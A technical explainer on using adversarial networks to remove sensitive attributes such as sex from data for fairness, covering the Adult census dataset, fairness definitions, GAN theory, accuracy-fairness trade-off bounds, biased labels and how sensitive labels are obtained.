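# Removing Sensitive Attributes from Data with Adversarial Generative Models

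## Why deleting the column is not enough, and how two competing networks can help

Adversarial removal of sensitive attributes is a family of machine-learning techniques that transform or generate data so that nobody can infer a personal characteristic, such as sex, race or age, from the result. The usual purpose is to prevent discrimination. Lenders and employers use classifiers, programs that learn from past records to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. A classifier that learns from records of unequal treatment tends to reproduce it. The techniques train two neural networks against each other: one transforms or generates the data, and the other, the adversary, tries to recover the characteristic from the output. If the adversary does no better than guessing, the characteristic has presumably been removed.

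A much simpler remedy is to delete the column that holds the sensitive attribute, S. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it as ineffective, because other columns, called proxies, predict S. Home address is a familiar proxy. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, recounts that when Amazon introduced free same-day delivery, the service area left out mostly Black ZIP codes in some US cities. A proxy can also be spread across many pieces of data. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives the example of a Facebook user whose "sex" and "interested in" fields have been deleted. Months of online activity would almost surely still reveal that the user is gay, even if no single item did and nobody had noticed the pattern.

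### The Adult census data

Most of the evidence on this subject comes from one dataset, Adult, also known as Census Income. It has 48,842 records of working people, which Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census database, according to UCI's *Adult* page. Each record has 14 columns, including age, education, occupation, weekly hours, marital status, race and sex, and the task is to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the dataset to the Census Bureau's Current Population Survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that use it.

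The file holds 32,650 men and 16,192 women. Kamiran and Calders (2011) report in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* that the share of high earners is 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) calculate in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* that the women's share is 0.36 of the men's. Together, these figures imply that about 30% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners.

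Kamiran and Calders then trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts people by a sequence of simple questions, once with the sex column and once without it. With the column, the tree predicted high income for men more often than for women by 16.48 points. Without it, the gap was 16.65 points, so deleting the column did not narrow it. Besse and colleagues found that deletion barely changed the ratio between the sexes or the accuracy in three kinds of classifier. They also tried a test that French courts accept as proof of discrimination, which changes only the sex on a record and checks whether the decision changes. The test detected no discrimination because the other columns already carried the information about sex.

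Other columns in the Adult dataset can reveal a person's sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) documents that the "relationship" column includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", which identify sex directly. "Married" alone fits either sex, but marital status becomes informative when combined with other columns. In a larger file from the same survey, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) found five men for every woman among high earners who live with a spouse. Working hours are also informative, since about seven times as many men as women in Adult work more than 40 hours a week, although the file has only twice as many men.

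Deleting the proxies as well may not be enough, because other columns can serve as proxies for the deleted ones. In an experiment on Adult, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) treated marital status as the attribute to hide and left it out of training, and the resulting classifier relied on the relationship column, which is more or less a finer-grained version of it. Deleting proxies can also reduce accuracy. When Kamiran and Calders deleted sex and then the most closely correlated columns one after another, the gap shrank but accuracy also fell, because a column such as working hours is informative about income as well as about sex.

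Deleting the column does sometimes help, though. In the same decision-tree test on a Dutch census file, deletion cut the gap from 34.91 points to 17.92. How much it helps depends on which proxies the file contains, and can only be determined by measuring.

Results on Adult need caution for two reasons. First, a program that predicts "low income" for everybody treats the sexes identically and is right about 76% of the time, while Kamiran and Calders' unmodified decision tree reached 86%, so fairness methods are competing within a range of about ten points. Second, the 50,000-dollar threshold is an odd choice. Ding and colleagues show that it was at the 76th percentile of US incomes in 1994, but at the 89th for women. When they lowered the threshold to about 25,000 dollars, equalising the groups reduced accuracy significantly more. Adult can therefore make a fairness method seem to lose less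 accuracy than it would on other data.

### Three definitions of fairness

There are three common definitions of "treats the sexes identically." In these definitions, Y is the true outcome (1 for high income), Ŷ is the prediction, and S is the sensitive attribute, which is 0 or 1.

Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable predictions in each group:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1)$$

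The difference between the two sides is the parity gap, which some papers call risk difference. The 16.48 and 16.65 points above are parity gaps.

Equality of opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, looks only at people whose true outcome is favourable:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=1)$$

Their stricter condition, equalized odds, also demands equal rates among people whose true outcome is unfavourable:

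$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=0, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=1, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

In a hypothetical example, 30 of 100 men and 10 of 100 women have high incomes. Sex and true income divide these people into four cells. For each of four hypothetical classifiers, the table shows how many people in each cell are predicted to have high incomes.

| Classifier satisfies | Men, high income (30) | Men, low income (70) | Women, high income (10) | Women, low income (90) | Predicted high, men / women |
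|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 20 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20% / 20% |
| Equality of opportunity | 24 | 14 | 8 | 9 | 38% / 17% |
| Equalized odds | 24 | 14 | 8 | 18 | 38% / 26% |
| Perfect prediction | 30 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 30% / 10% |

The first classifier achieves parity only by passing over ten high-earning men and selecting ten low-earning women, which the definition allows. The second finds 80% of the high earners of each sex (24 of 30 men and 8 of 10 women) but wrongly selects 20% of the low-earning men and only 10% of the low-earning women. The third removes that difference but still leaves a parity gap of 12 points.

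The dispute centers on the last row, where a perfect classifier automatically satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity by 20 points. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity, but their objection holds only if the labels can be trusted. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, point out that data meant to record who commits crimes actually record whom the police arrest, and predicting a skewed label perfectly does not make a classifier fair. They also note that all three definitions concern group averages and guarantee nothing for any individual.

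### How an ordinary GAN works

The adversarial approach borrows its machinery from the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, invented to produce artificial data that resemble a real collection. A GAN has two networks. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into an artificial record G(z). The discriminator D takes a record x of unstated origin and outputs its estimate of the probability that x is real. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks act on a single quantity:

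$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is large when D gives real records values near 1, and the second is large when D gives artificial records values near 0. Training adjusts D to raise V and G to lower it.

The two networks take turns. The program draws a batch of real records and a batch of artificial ones, and adjusts D's parameters slightly in the direction that raises V. Then it draws fresh random numbers, adjusts G's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers V, and starts again. Goodfellow and colleagues allow several updates of D for each update of G but used one, which takes the least computation. They also recommend training G to maximise log D(G(z)) instead, because early in training the artificial records are so poor that the second term of V is almost flat and gives G little to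 learn from.

What does the discriminator end up measuring? Hold G fixed, and write p_g for the distribution of its artificial records. At any given x, the discriminator's output contributes p_data(x) log D(x) + p_g(x) log(1 − D(x)) to V. An expression of the form a log y + b log(1 − y) peaks at y = a/(a + b), so the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

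If some type of record is three times as common in the real data as among the fakes, the best discriminator outputs 0.75 for it. Putting D* back into V gives

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + 2 \cdot JSD(p_{data} \,\|\, p_g)$$

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a measure of how much two distributions differ. It is zero only when they are identical, and then D* is ½ everywhere. The best discriminator's score is thus a measurement of the difference between two populations, and the generator's training shrinks that difference.

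The proof that the generator converges on the real distribution assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity and that the discriminator reaches its optimum, D*, at every step. Any weaker discriminator scores lower than D* and so understates the difference between the two distributions.

### Changing the question

Nothing in this argument requires the two populations to be real and artificial records. They can be women and men. Replace the generator with an encoder, a network that turns each person's record X into a list of numbers R, the representation. Replace the discriminator with an adversary that outputs its estimate of the probability that S = 1, given R. The game becomes

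$$\min_{Enc} \max_{Adv} \; \mathbb{E}[\,S \log Adv(R) + (1-S)\log(1 - Adv(R))\,]$$

By the same algebra, when the two groups are of equal size, the best adversary's score is −log 2 plus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the women's representations and the men's. If even the best possible adversary does no better than chance, the two distributions are identical and R contains no information about S.

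Played on its own, this game has a worthless solution. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, observe that the encoder can win by turning every record into the same constant. Training therefore needs a second goal, such as predicting Y from R or reconstructing X from it. In outline, the encoder minimises

$$\text{loss of useful information} + \lambda \times \text{adversary's success}$$

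where λ, the fairness weight, sets how much usefulness to give up for how much concealment.

Accuracy can overstate the adversary's success when the groups differ in size. On Adult, an adversary that always predicts "man" is right 67% of the time without using the record. The balanced error rate corrects for this by averaging the error rates on the two groups. Always predicting "man" gives an error rate of 0 on men and 1 on women, which averages to 0.5, the same as guessing. As with a GAN, an adversary trained in practice may fail just because it is weak, and a stronger network could still find S in the same representation.

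### Where the idea came from

The idea of learning by defeating a predictor is older than GANs. Edwards and Storkey trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1991 "predictability minimization", which was not concerned with fairness. It trained a network to describe data with binary numbers such that a predictor could not work out any of them from the others.

Research on fairness began separately and did not use an adversary at first. In 2013 Richard Zemel and colleagues published learned fair representations, a method that replaces each person's data with probabilities of belonging to various clusters. Training chooses the clusters so that membership helps predict the outcome but reveals nothing about S. Ding and colleagues credit this work with introducing the idea of changing the data's representation to meet a fairness criterion, and with helping to make Adult the standard test.

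The last idea came from domain adaptation, which aims to make a classifier trained on one source of data work on another. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) and its longer successor, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) by Yaroslav Ganin and colleagues, train features so that a second classifier cannot tell which source they came from. They use a gradient reversal layer between the features and the source classifier, which passes the features through unchanged but flips the sign of the correction signal on its way back. An ordinary training step then improves the source classifier while changing the features to make their source harder to identify.

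Edwards and Storkey, who cite Ganin's work as their inspiration, pursued Zemel's goal by training an adversary to predict a sensitive attribute instead of the data source.

### Three things the first network can produce

An encoder's output is a *representation*, perhaps a few dozen numbers with no column names. It lets an organisation have one team clean the data and others build classifiers from the result, which Edwards and Storkey give as a main advantage. If the representation R contains nothing about the sensitive attribute S, no calculation on R alone can recover S, so every classifier that uses only R satisfies demographic parity, whatever its builder intended. The drawback is that the individual numbers have no clear meaning, so a lender can't cite one of them to explain why it refused a loan.

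An *edited record* keeps the original columns but changes some of their values. A lender in a regulated market would prefer this form because staff and auditors can still read it. To illustrate the idea, Edwards and Storkey overlaid text on photographs of faces and trained a network to remove the text.

The third possibility is a *synthetic dataset* of people who do not exist, which is what FairGAN generates. It would appeal to a statistics office or a company that wants to publish data for outsiders to train on. Because the network also generates the labels, it can narrow the income gap in them, which an encoder does not change. But FairGAN does not provide a way to clean a new applicant's record, so a classifier trained on the synthetic data will receive the actual record, with "Husband" or "Wife" still in the relationship column.

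## Deciding what must be independent of what, and the least it can cost

Whether the output is a representation, an edited record or a synthetic dataset, the designer first has to decide what "removed" means. One option is to make the output independent of S outright, so that men's outputs have the same distribution as women's. The other is to require independence only among people with the same true outcome. High-earning men then look like high-earning women, and low-earning men like low-earning women, but the sexes may still differ overall. For a representation R, the two conditions are

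$$R \perp S \qquad \text{or} \qquad R \perp S \mid Y$$

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of" and the bar restricts the comparison to people who share the same Y. Just as outright independence guarantees demographic parity for every classifier that uses only R, independence given Y guarantees equalized odds.

Either condition must hold for the output as a whole, so checking each column separately is not enough. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two yes/no columns that each have the same distribution in both groups. The columns agree for every member of one group and disagree for every member of the other, so together they reveal each member's group.

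The choice between the conditions depends mostly on whether Y is trustworthy. A lender with good repayment records has a reason to condition on repayment, because it wants to predict real differences in repayment. But if an employer's past ratings reflect managers' prejudice, conditioning on them would preserve that prejudice.

Privacy is also a reason for conditioning. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a hospital that shares numerical summaries of chest X-rays so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide which patients had a chest tube. In their data, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without, so anyone who learns the diagnosis can already make a good guess about the tube. Hiding the tube completely would therefore damage the diagnostic information the hospital wants to share. He, Li and colleagues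 argue for removing only what the summaries reveal about the tube beyond what the diagnosis reveals.

### Why a useful score cannot satisfy both

It would be convenient to demand both conditions at once, but when the outcome rate differs between the groups, only a useless score can meet them. The proof is short. Take any yes/no statement about a score, such as "the score is above 0.7". Let a₁ be the probability that it holds for people with Y = 1, and a₀ the probability for people with Y = 0. If the score is independent of S given Y, then a₁ and a₀ are the same in both groups. In a group with outcome rate p_s, the statement holds with probability p_s a₁ + (1 − p_s) a₀. Subtracting one group from the other leaves

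$$(p_1 - p_0)(a_1 - a_0)$$

Outright independence requires this difference to be zero. Since p₁ and p₀ differ, a₁ must equal a₀ for every statement about the score. The score then has the same distribution whether Y is 1 or 0, so it carries no information about Y.

The formula also gives the parity gap that remains under equalized odds. For the third classifier in the earlier hypothetical table, the gap is (0.3 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.12, which matches the 12 points found there. A more accurate classifier leaves a larger gap, up to the full 20 points for a perfect one.

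### The least that parity can cost

Demographic parity rules out perfect prediction when outcome rates differ between groups. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out how much error parity forces. Let p₀ and p₁ be the groups' true outcome rates, q₀ and q₁ the rates at which a classifier predicts the favourable outcome for each group, and Err₀ and Err₁ its error rates on each group.

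If 30% of a group have high incomes and the classifier predicts high incomes for 20%, it must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. In general,

$$|p_s - q_s| \le \text{Err}_s$$

Now go from p₀ to p₁ by way of q₀ and q₁. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance cannot exceed the length of the detour:

$$|p_0 - p_1| \le |p_0 - q_0| + |q_0 - q_1| + |q_1 - p_1|$$

The middle term is the parity gap, and the terms on either side of it are at most Err₀ and Err₁. Rearranging gives

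$$\text{Err}_0 + \text{Err}_1 \ge |p_0 - p_1| - |q_0 - q_1|$$

Under exact parity, the last term is zero, so the two error rates sum to at least the difference in outcome rates. The first classifier in the hypothetical table reaches this minimum of 20 points, since it is wrong about 10% of the men and 10% of the women.

In the 45,222 Adult records without missing values, the difference in outcome rates between men and women is 0.1989, slightly more than in the full file. Zhao and Gordon give rates of 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, a difference of 0.197. A classifier with exact parity therefore has error rates for the two sexes that sum to at least 0.1989, so at least one sex has an error rate of 9.9% or more. If the designer allows a parity gap of 0.05, the minimum sum drops to 0.1489, and the higher of the two error rates is at least 7.4%.

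This bound limits the sum of the two groups' error rates. Overall accuracy also depends on the groups' sizes, so two classifiers with the same sum can differ in accuracy. Men make up about 67.5% of these records. A classifier that predicts perfectly for men and selects 31% of each sex makes all its errors on women, at a rate of 19.89%, and its overall accuracy is 93.5%. One that predicts perfectly for women and selects 11% of each sex makes all its errors on men, at the same rate, and its overall accuracy is 86.6%.

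The difference matters most when one group is small. In He and colleagues' X-rays, the rate of collapsed lung differs by 77 percentage points between images with and without a tube, but only 7% of the images show a tube. A detector with exact parity could classify 94% of all images correctly while missing most of the collapsed lungs among patients with tubes, and overall accuracy alone would not reveal this.

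The bound also applies to a classifier's total error, not to the accuracy it loses through debiasing. Ordinary classifiers already make many errors. Before debiasing, Zhao and Gordon's network on Adult had error rates that summed to 0.275, well above the bound. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such a network reaching parity without losing more accuracy, though only experiments can show whether it does.

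For an encoder, Zhao and Gordon derive a version that covers every classifier trained on R. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. "The classifier predicts high income" is one such event, so no classifier's parity gap can exceed the distance between the distributions of men's and women's representations. Substituting that distance for the parity gap gives a floor on the sum of the group errors for every classifier. Hiding sex better shrinks the distance and so raises the floor. The best possible adversary has a balanced error rate of half of one minus the distance. If that rate is 0.45, the distance is 0.10, and on Adult the group errors must sum to at least 0.0989.

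Some designers may want equal error rates instead, a condition called accuracy parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) proposes it because, unlike demographic parity, it never rules out a perfect classifier. Zhao and Gordon prove that hiding S helps to equalise error rates if the labels contain little noise and nearly the same prediction rule is right for both groups. On the Adult dataset, which apparently doesn't meet those conditions, strengthening the adversary cut the demographic parity gap from 0.189 to 0.028 but the difference in error rates only from 0.115 to 0.112. Designers who want equal error rates would do better to train for them directly.

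### What equalized odds costs

Equalized odds has no comparable minimum loss of accuracy, since a perfect classifier satisfies it. It reduces accuracy when the data predict one group's outcomes better than the other's. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with exam scores in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, using the weaker condition of equality of opportunity. In the advantaged group, unqualified people average 0 and qualified people average 4. In the disadvantaged group, the averages are 1 and 4, so the exam is worse at distinguishing qualified from unqualified people. Half of each group is qualified, and scores among the qualified and the unqualified each follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.

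The most accurate cut-offs are halfway between the averages, at 2 for the advantaged group and 2.5 for the disadvantaged group. They reject 2.3% of qualified people in the advantaged group and 6.7% in the disadvantaged group. Lowering the disadvantaged group's cut-off to 2 equalises these rejection rates, but 15.9% of its unqualified people then pass and its error rate rises from 6.7% to 9.1%. Raising the advantaged group's cut-off to 2.5 also equalises the rejection rates, but increases that group's error rate from 2.3% to 3.7%.

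Better data can reduce this loss of accuracy. Dutta and colleagues prove that an additional measurement makes a group's qualified and unqualified members easier to separate if and only if it contains information about the outcome that the existing columns lack. In their example, the lowest achievable error rate for the disadvantaged group would fall from 6.7% to 5.7% with a second exam on which its qualified members average one point more than its unqualified members.

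*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) proves that as predictions carry less information about S among people with the same outcome, each further reduction loses at least as much information about the outcome as an equal reduction before it. The result assumes the best achievable classifiers and allows them to randomise. The finding gives designers a reason to set a tolerance in advance, because removing the last traces of dependence loses at least as much information about the outcome, per unit removed, as removing the rest.

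Xu also gives the exact loss in usefulness from requiring equalized odds, but only under the demanding assumption that the other columns are independent of S given Y. In that case, the most useful classifier that satisfies equalized odds is the best one that ignores S. The Adult dataset does not meet this assumption, because "Husband" and "Wife" reveal sex at any income. Xu suggests transforming the columns first so that they do meet it.

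### One representation for every later task

Zemel and colleagues hoped that a single cleaned representation could serve every later task. Lechner and colleagues prove that this is mostly impossible, for different reasons under demographic parity and equalized odds.

Demographic parity can fail when the population changes. For any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a population in which it accepts nearly everyone from one group and rejects nearly everyone from the other, so the parity gap is close to 1. Hence no representation can guarantee parity in every population unless it maps everyone to the same value.

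That population is extreme, but milder shifts also do damage. Suppose R takes only the values "high" and "low", and 20% of each sex is "high" in the training data. At a bank branch near a large engineering firm, 60% of the male applicants might be "high", compared with 20% of the women. A classifier that approves the "high" applicants would then have a parity gap of 40 points at that branch, even though the encoder made R independent of sex in the training data, as its designer intended.

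Parity compares rates within each group, so a change in the groups' sizes does no harm on its own. The harm comes from changes in who applies within a group. Lechner and colleagues' illustration is slightly misleading because it describes a change in group sizes, from 10,000 and 20,000 in the training data to 80 and 37 applicants at a branch. By the triangle inequality, if the distributions of men's and women's representations each move by at most 0.03 in total variation distance, a parity gap that was zero can grow to at most 0.06. Those distributions are therefore worth monitoring.

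With equalized odds, the guarantee fails even if the population never changes. Suppose R allows perfect prediction of two labels, such as high income and long working hours. A user can apply the hours classifier to the income task. For equalized odds to hold whatever the user does, long hours must be equally common among high-earning men and women, and equally common among low-earning men and women. The same must be true with income and hours exchanged. Lechner and colleagues show that these conditions hold together only if men and women have equal rates of high income and equal rates of long hours. If either rate differs, no representation can allow perfect accuracy on both tasks and guarantee equalized odds for both. The only exceptions are trivial ones, in which the tasks have identical labels or exactly opposite ones, and their lemma overlooks the second case.

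The theorem covers perfect accuracy and exact fairness, and Lechner and colleagues leave approximate versions to later work. *Fair Representation* (2021) gives approximate guarantees for several definitions at once, but finds that exact guarantees are possible only when the definitions do not conflict.

A representation can still provide two limited but useful guarantees. If the designer knows the population and it stays the same, the representation can guarantee demographic parity for every classifier and task. It can also guarantee equalized odds for one named task whose labels the designer had during training. A vendor who promises more should have to explain which assumption has changed.

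### When the recorded labels are themselves biased

Every accuracy loss so far has been measured on the assumption that the recorded Y is correct. Suppose instead that 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, that 30 of each are qualified, and that prejudiced managers recorded all 30 qualified men but only 10 of the qualified women as qualified. A classifier that identifies all 60 qualified people satisfies demographic parity. Scored against the managers' records, it appears to make 20 mistakes, all about women. This is the minimum error in Zhao and Gordon's bound, but the classifier's true error is zero. A classifier that copies the records appears perfect and appears to satisfy equalized odds, but it rejects 20 qualified women.

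In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) tested this reply experimentally. True labels are rarely available, so they simulated the bias. They used COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants from a Florida county, and treated its record of who reoffended within two years as the truth. They then corrupted the labels and resampled the data so that the true reoffending rates were equal across groups. Fairer classifiers were less accurate on the corrupted labels, as usual, but more accurate on the original ones, and this advantage grew with the amount of corruption.

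This result depends on the true rates being equal. On a version of COMPAS where they differed, enforcing parity helped only when the label bias was large; below that, it lowered accuracy even against the uncorrupted labels. Wick and colleagues also found that when the training sample had too few favourable cases from the protected group, and so did not match the test population, two standard fairness methods overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group in the test data.

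Dutta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from nearly the opposite premise. They assume that the labels are right and that the other columns measure the disadvantaged group less well. In their exam example, if that group's unqualified members averaged 0, like the other group's, a cut-off of 2 would be the most accurate for both groups, even though it appears to sacrifice accuracy on the observed scores. They prove that there is always an ideal world in which the fair classifier is also the most accurate. But they construct that world to fit the classifier, and other worlds may fit equally well, so its existence is not evidence that better measurement would reveal it.

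The reply is sound, but using it requires saying where the bias lies. It is not obvious that the reply applies to Adult. The income label may be quite accurate even if the pay itself was discriminatory. The label becomes biased when somebody uses it as a stand-in for something else, such as ability. The location of the bias also affects how much accuracy is lost by enforcing parity. In the simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), the loss was slight or considerable depending on which feature carried the historical bias.

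The data can help a little in choosing an assumption. Favier and Calders, in *How to be Fair?*, describe conditions that the observed data must meet if a particular kind of bias corrupted a fair original. Checking these conditions can refute the assumption but can't prove it. Chouldechova and Roth point out that the loss of accuracy is visible at once, whereas the gain depends on believing that the recorded world should not be reproduced.

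Biased labels are a bigger problem for equalized odds than for demographic parity, because equalized odds is defined using the labels. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) calls this the "biased ruler effect". In one experiment on photographs of faces, corrupting the labels more heavily reduced the gap between groups from 11.4 to 10.0 points when measured against the corrupted labels, but increased it from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against clean labels.

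### From purpose to target

| Purpose | What to make independent of S | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Equalise selection rates because past discrimination shaped the recorded outcomes | The output, outright | Lower accuracy against the records; the case for it needs a stated account of the bias |
| Let unknown users train classifiers for unknown tasks | The output, outright | Demographic parity while the population stays the same; no promise of equalized odds |
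| Prevent anyone who sees the data from inferring S | The output, outright | Loss of task information that is bound up with S |
| Make one decision for which reliable outcome records exist | The output, among people with the same outcome | A remaining parity gap, which grows with the classifier's accuracy |
| Avoid wrongly refusing qualified people in one group more than another | The output, among people with Y = 1 | Unqualified people's error rates may still differ by group |
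| Share data for one authorised task | The output, among people with the same task label | Recipients can still guess S as far as the task label reveals it |
| Make several decisions, each with reliable records | A separate output for each decision, given that decision's outcome | Users must not combine the outputs, which together may reveal S |
| Allow some effects of S and remove others | Only the effects along the causal paths judged unfair | A need for a causal graph that people can defend |

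## Obtaining labels for the sensitive attribute

The adversary can be trained to predict S only on data from people whose S is recorded, whichever target the designer chooses. An organisation that wants to remove race or sex from its data must therefore first find out people's race or sex. Many organisations have never collected this information, and the law forbids some of them to ask for it.

The labels are necessary only for training, because a trained encoder transforms a new applicant's record without S. By contrast, the remedy that Hardt and colleagues proposed adjusts each prediction according to the person's group, so it needs S for every applicant.

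### How many labels the adversary needs

Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, tested how far a small labelled sample would go. They worked at Google, where designers of recommender systems often don't know users' race or age. On Adult, they trained a network whose single hidden layer, with 128 units, produces the representation g(x). A classifier f predicts income from it, and the adversary a predicts sex. Training minimises

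$$\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{everyone}} L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) \;+\; \sum_{(x,s)\,\in\,\text{labelled}} L_S\big(a(J_\lambda(g(x))),\,s\big)$$

where L_Y and L_S are the losses for predicting income and sex, and J_λ is a gradient reversal layer that multiplies the correction signal by −λ. The two sums run over different people: everyone in the training data contributes to the income task, but only the labelled sample trains the adversary.

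Without an adversary, the network was 82.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 19.1 points. Beutel and colleagues then tried labelled samples of 500 to 4,000 people, averaging ten runs for each setting. In most settings, even a sample of 500, 1.5% of the training data, significantly affected the fairness measures.

Samples with equal numbers of men and women narrowed the gaps much more than samples with Adult's two-thirds majority of men, and their results varied less from run to run, but they also reduced accuracy more. Balanced samples are hard to collect when a group is rare. If 5% of customers belong to the group, finding 250 members means asking roughly 5,000 randomly chosen customers.

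The figure of 500 is not a general rule. Sex is easy to learn in Adult, where the values "Husband" and "Wife" reveal it, and a subtler attribute would probably need more examples. Beutel and colleagues measured the gaps in the income predictions but did not test whether a new attacker could recover sex from the representation. Over 100,000 training steps of 32 people, the adversary trained on each member of a 500-person sample about 6,400 times. It could have memorised many of them instead of learning what distinguishes men from women in general.

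Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) are less optimistic about small samples in *Semi-FairVAE*, arguing that scarce labels make it hard to train a strong adversary and can leave the representation unfair. Both findings can be right, since a weak adversary may narrow one classifier's parity gap but leave information about S that a stronger network could recover. Their method also uses the unlabelled records. One model captures information about S by learning to predict it, while a second learns a representation from which an adversary removes that information. They report good fairness with limited labels on two datasets.

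### Whom to label

The choice of people the adversary trains on also determines which fairness notion results. If it trains on people with either outcome, the encoder must hide S for everyone, which leads towards demographic parity. If it trains only on high earners, the result is equality of opportunity, because the encoder has to make high-earning men and women look alike but may leave differences among low earners.

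Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with a filter for dangerous online content, where S is the topic. If the adversary sees only harmless posts, the filter learns not to flag harmless posts because of their topic, but it can still learn topic-specific slurs. Their experiments on Adult matched the theory. Training the adversary on high earners did most to equalise the rates at which the classifier recognised high earners of each sex, and training it on low earners did the same for low earners. Mixed samples improved all the measures.

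A designer who wants demographic parity should balance the sexes in the mixed sample but draw people at random within each sex. Suppose the sample instead has equal numbers of high-earning men, low-earning men, high-earning women and low-earning women. The adversary then can't infer sex from a representation that reveals only a person's true income, because half of each sex in the sample has a high income. In the actual population, the same representation leaves a parity gap of about 20 points.

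For equalized odds, *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) includes an option to give the adversary the outcome, here income, along with the representation. The encoder then learns to remove only the information about sex that income doesn't already reveal.

If the outcome is already recorded, researchers can also use it to reduce labelling effort. In the Adult dataset, about 15% of high earners are women. To find 250 high-earning women, a researcher would have to survey roughly 6,900 people chosen at random, but about 1,700 if they surveyed only high earners.

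### Missing, inferred and wrong labels

*A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) groups the remedies by what the organisation knows. If it has labels for some people, it can infer the rest from other columns, or use a model that learned to predict S on a related dataset. If it has no labels, it can't train an adversary to predict S. Most methods for this case instead look for people for whom the classifier is inaccurate and try to improve its accuracy for them. This may help an unknown minority, but the aim is equal accuracy, and the methods don't hide the sensitive attribute.

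Inferred labels contain errors, and Kenfack and colleagues note that self-reported ones do too. The damage depends on whether the errors are random. Suppose the two groups are equally large and a fraction e of each has the wrong label, regardless of anything else in the record. Writing S̃ for the recorded label,

$$P(R \mid \tilde S=1) - P(R \mid \tilde S=0) = (1-2e)\,\big[P(R \mid S=1) - P(R \mid S=0)\big]$$

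With 20% of labels wrong, every difference between the groups shrinks to 60% of its true size, so a true parity gap of 10 points is measured as 6. The adversary's training signal shrinks more, to about 36% when the groups are already similar, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence then varies roughly with the square of the difference. The target stays the same, since the measured difference is zero only when the true difference is zero, unless exactly half the labels are wrong. A larger fairness weight and more data can partly compensate for the weaker signal.

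Errors that depend on the record are much worse. Suppose a tool guesses the sex of 100 men and 100 women from their job titles. It labels 80 of the men and 20 of the women "man" and everyone else "woman". The table shows a possible classifier.

| Tool's label | Men approved | Women approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man" | 40 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 40 of 100 |
| "Woman" | 20 of 20 | 20 of 80 | 40 of 100 |
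| Both labels | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 200 |

Parity is perfect when measured with the tool's labels, but the true gap is 40 points, even though the error rate is still 20%. Using these labels to train an adversary would train the encoder to hide job titles, but other signs of sex could remain.

An organisation that relies on inferred labels should therefore collect true labels from at least a small random sample of people and keep them for testing. This test sample may have to be larger than the training sample. For example, if it contains 250 men and 250 women, with approval rates of 30% and 10%, the measured gap of 20 percentage points is uncertain by about seven points either way.

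### Several attributes and their combinations

Hiding sex and age separately does not hide their combination. Suppose there are equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women, and a classifier approves all the older men and younger women but nobody else. Both parity gaps are zero because it approves half of each sex and half of each age group, yet it rejects every older woman. To prevent this, the adversary has to predict the combination, with one output for each of the four groups.

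The number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, five racial categories and four age bands make 40 groups, or 80 cells once each group is split by outcome. The next table shows one cell in random samples with Adult's proportions of women and high earners. The last two rows assume, for illustration, that 10% of high-earning women belong to a particular racial minority and that a quarter of those are over 50.

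| People in the cell | Sample of 500 | Sample of 2,000 | All of Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 500 | 2,000 | 48,842 |
| Women | 166 | 663 | 16,192 |
| Women with high incomes | 18 | 73 | about 1,800 |
| … in the racial minority | 2 | 7 | about 180 |
| … and over 50 | 0 or 1 | 2 | about 45 |

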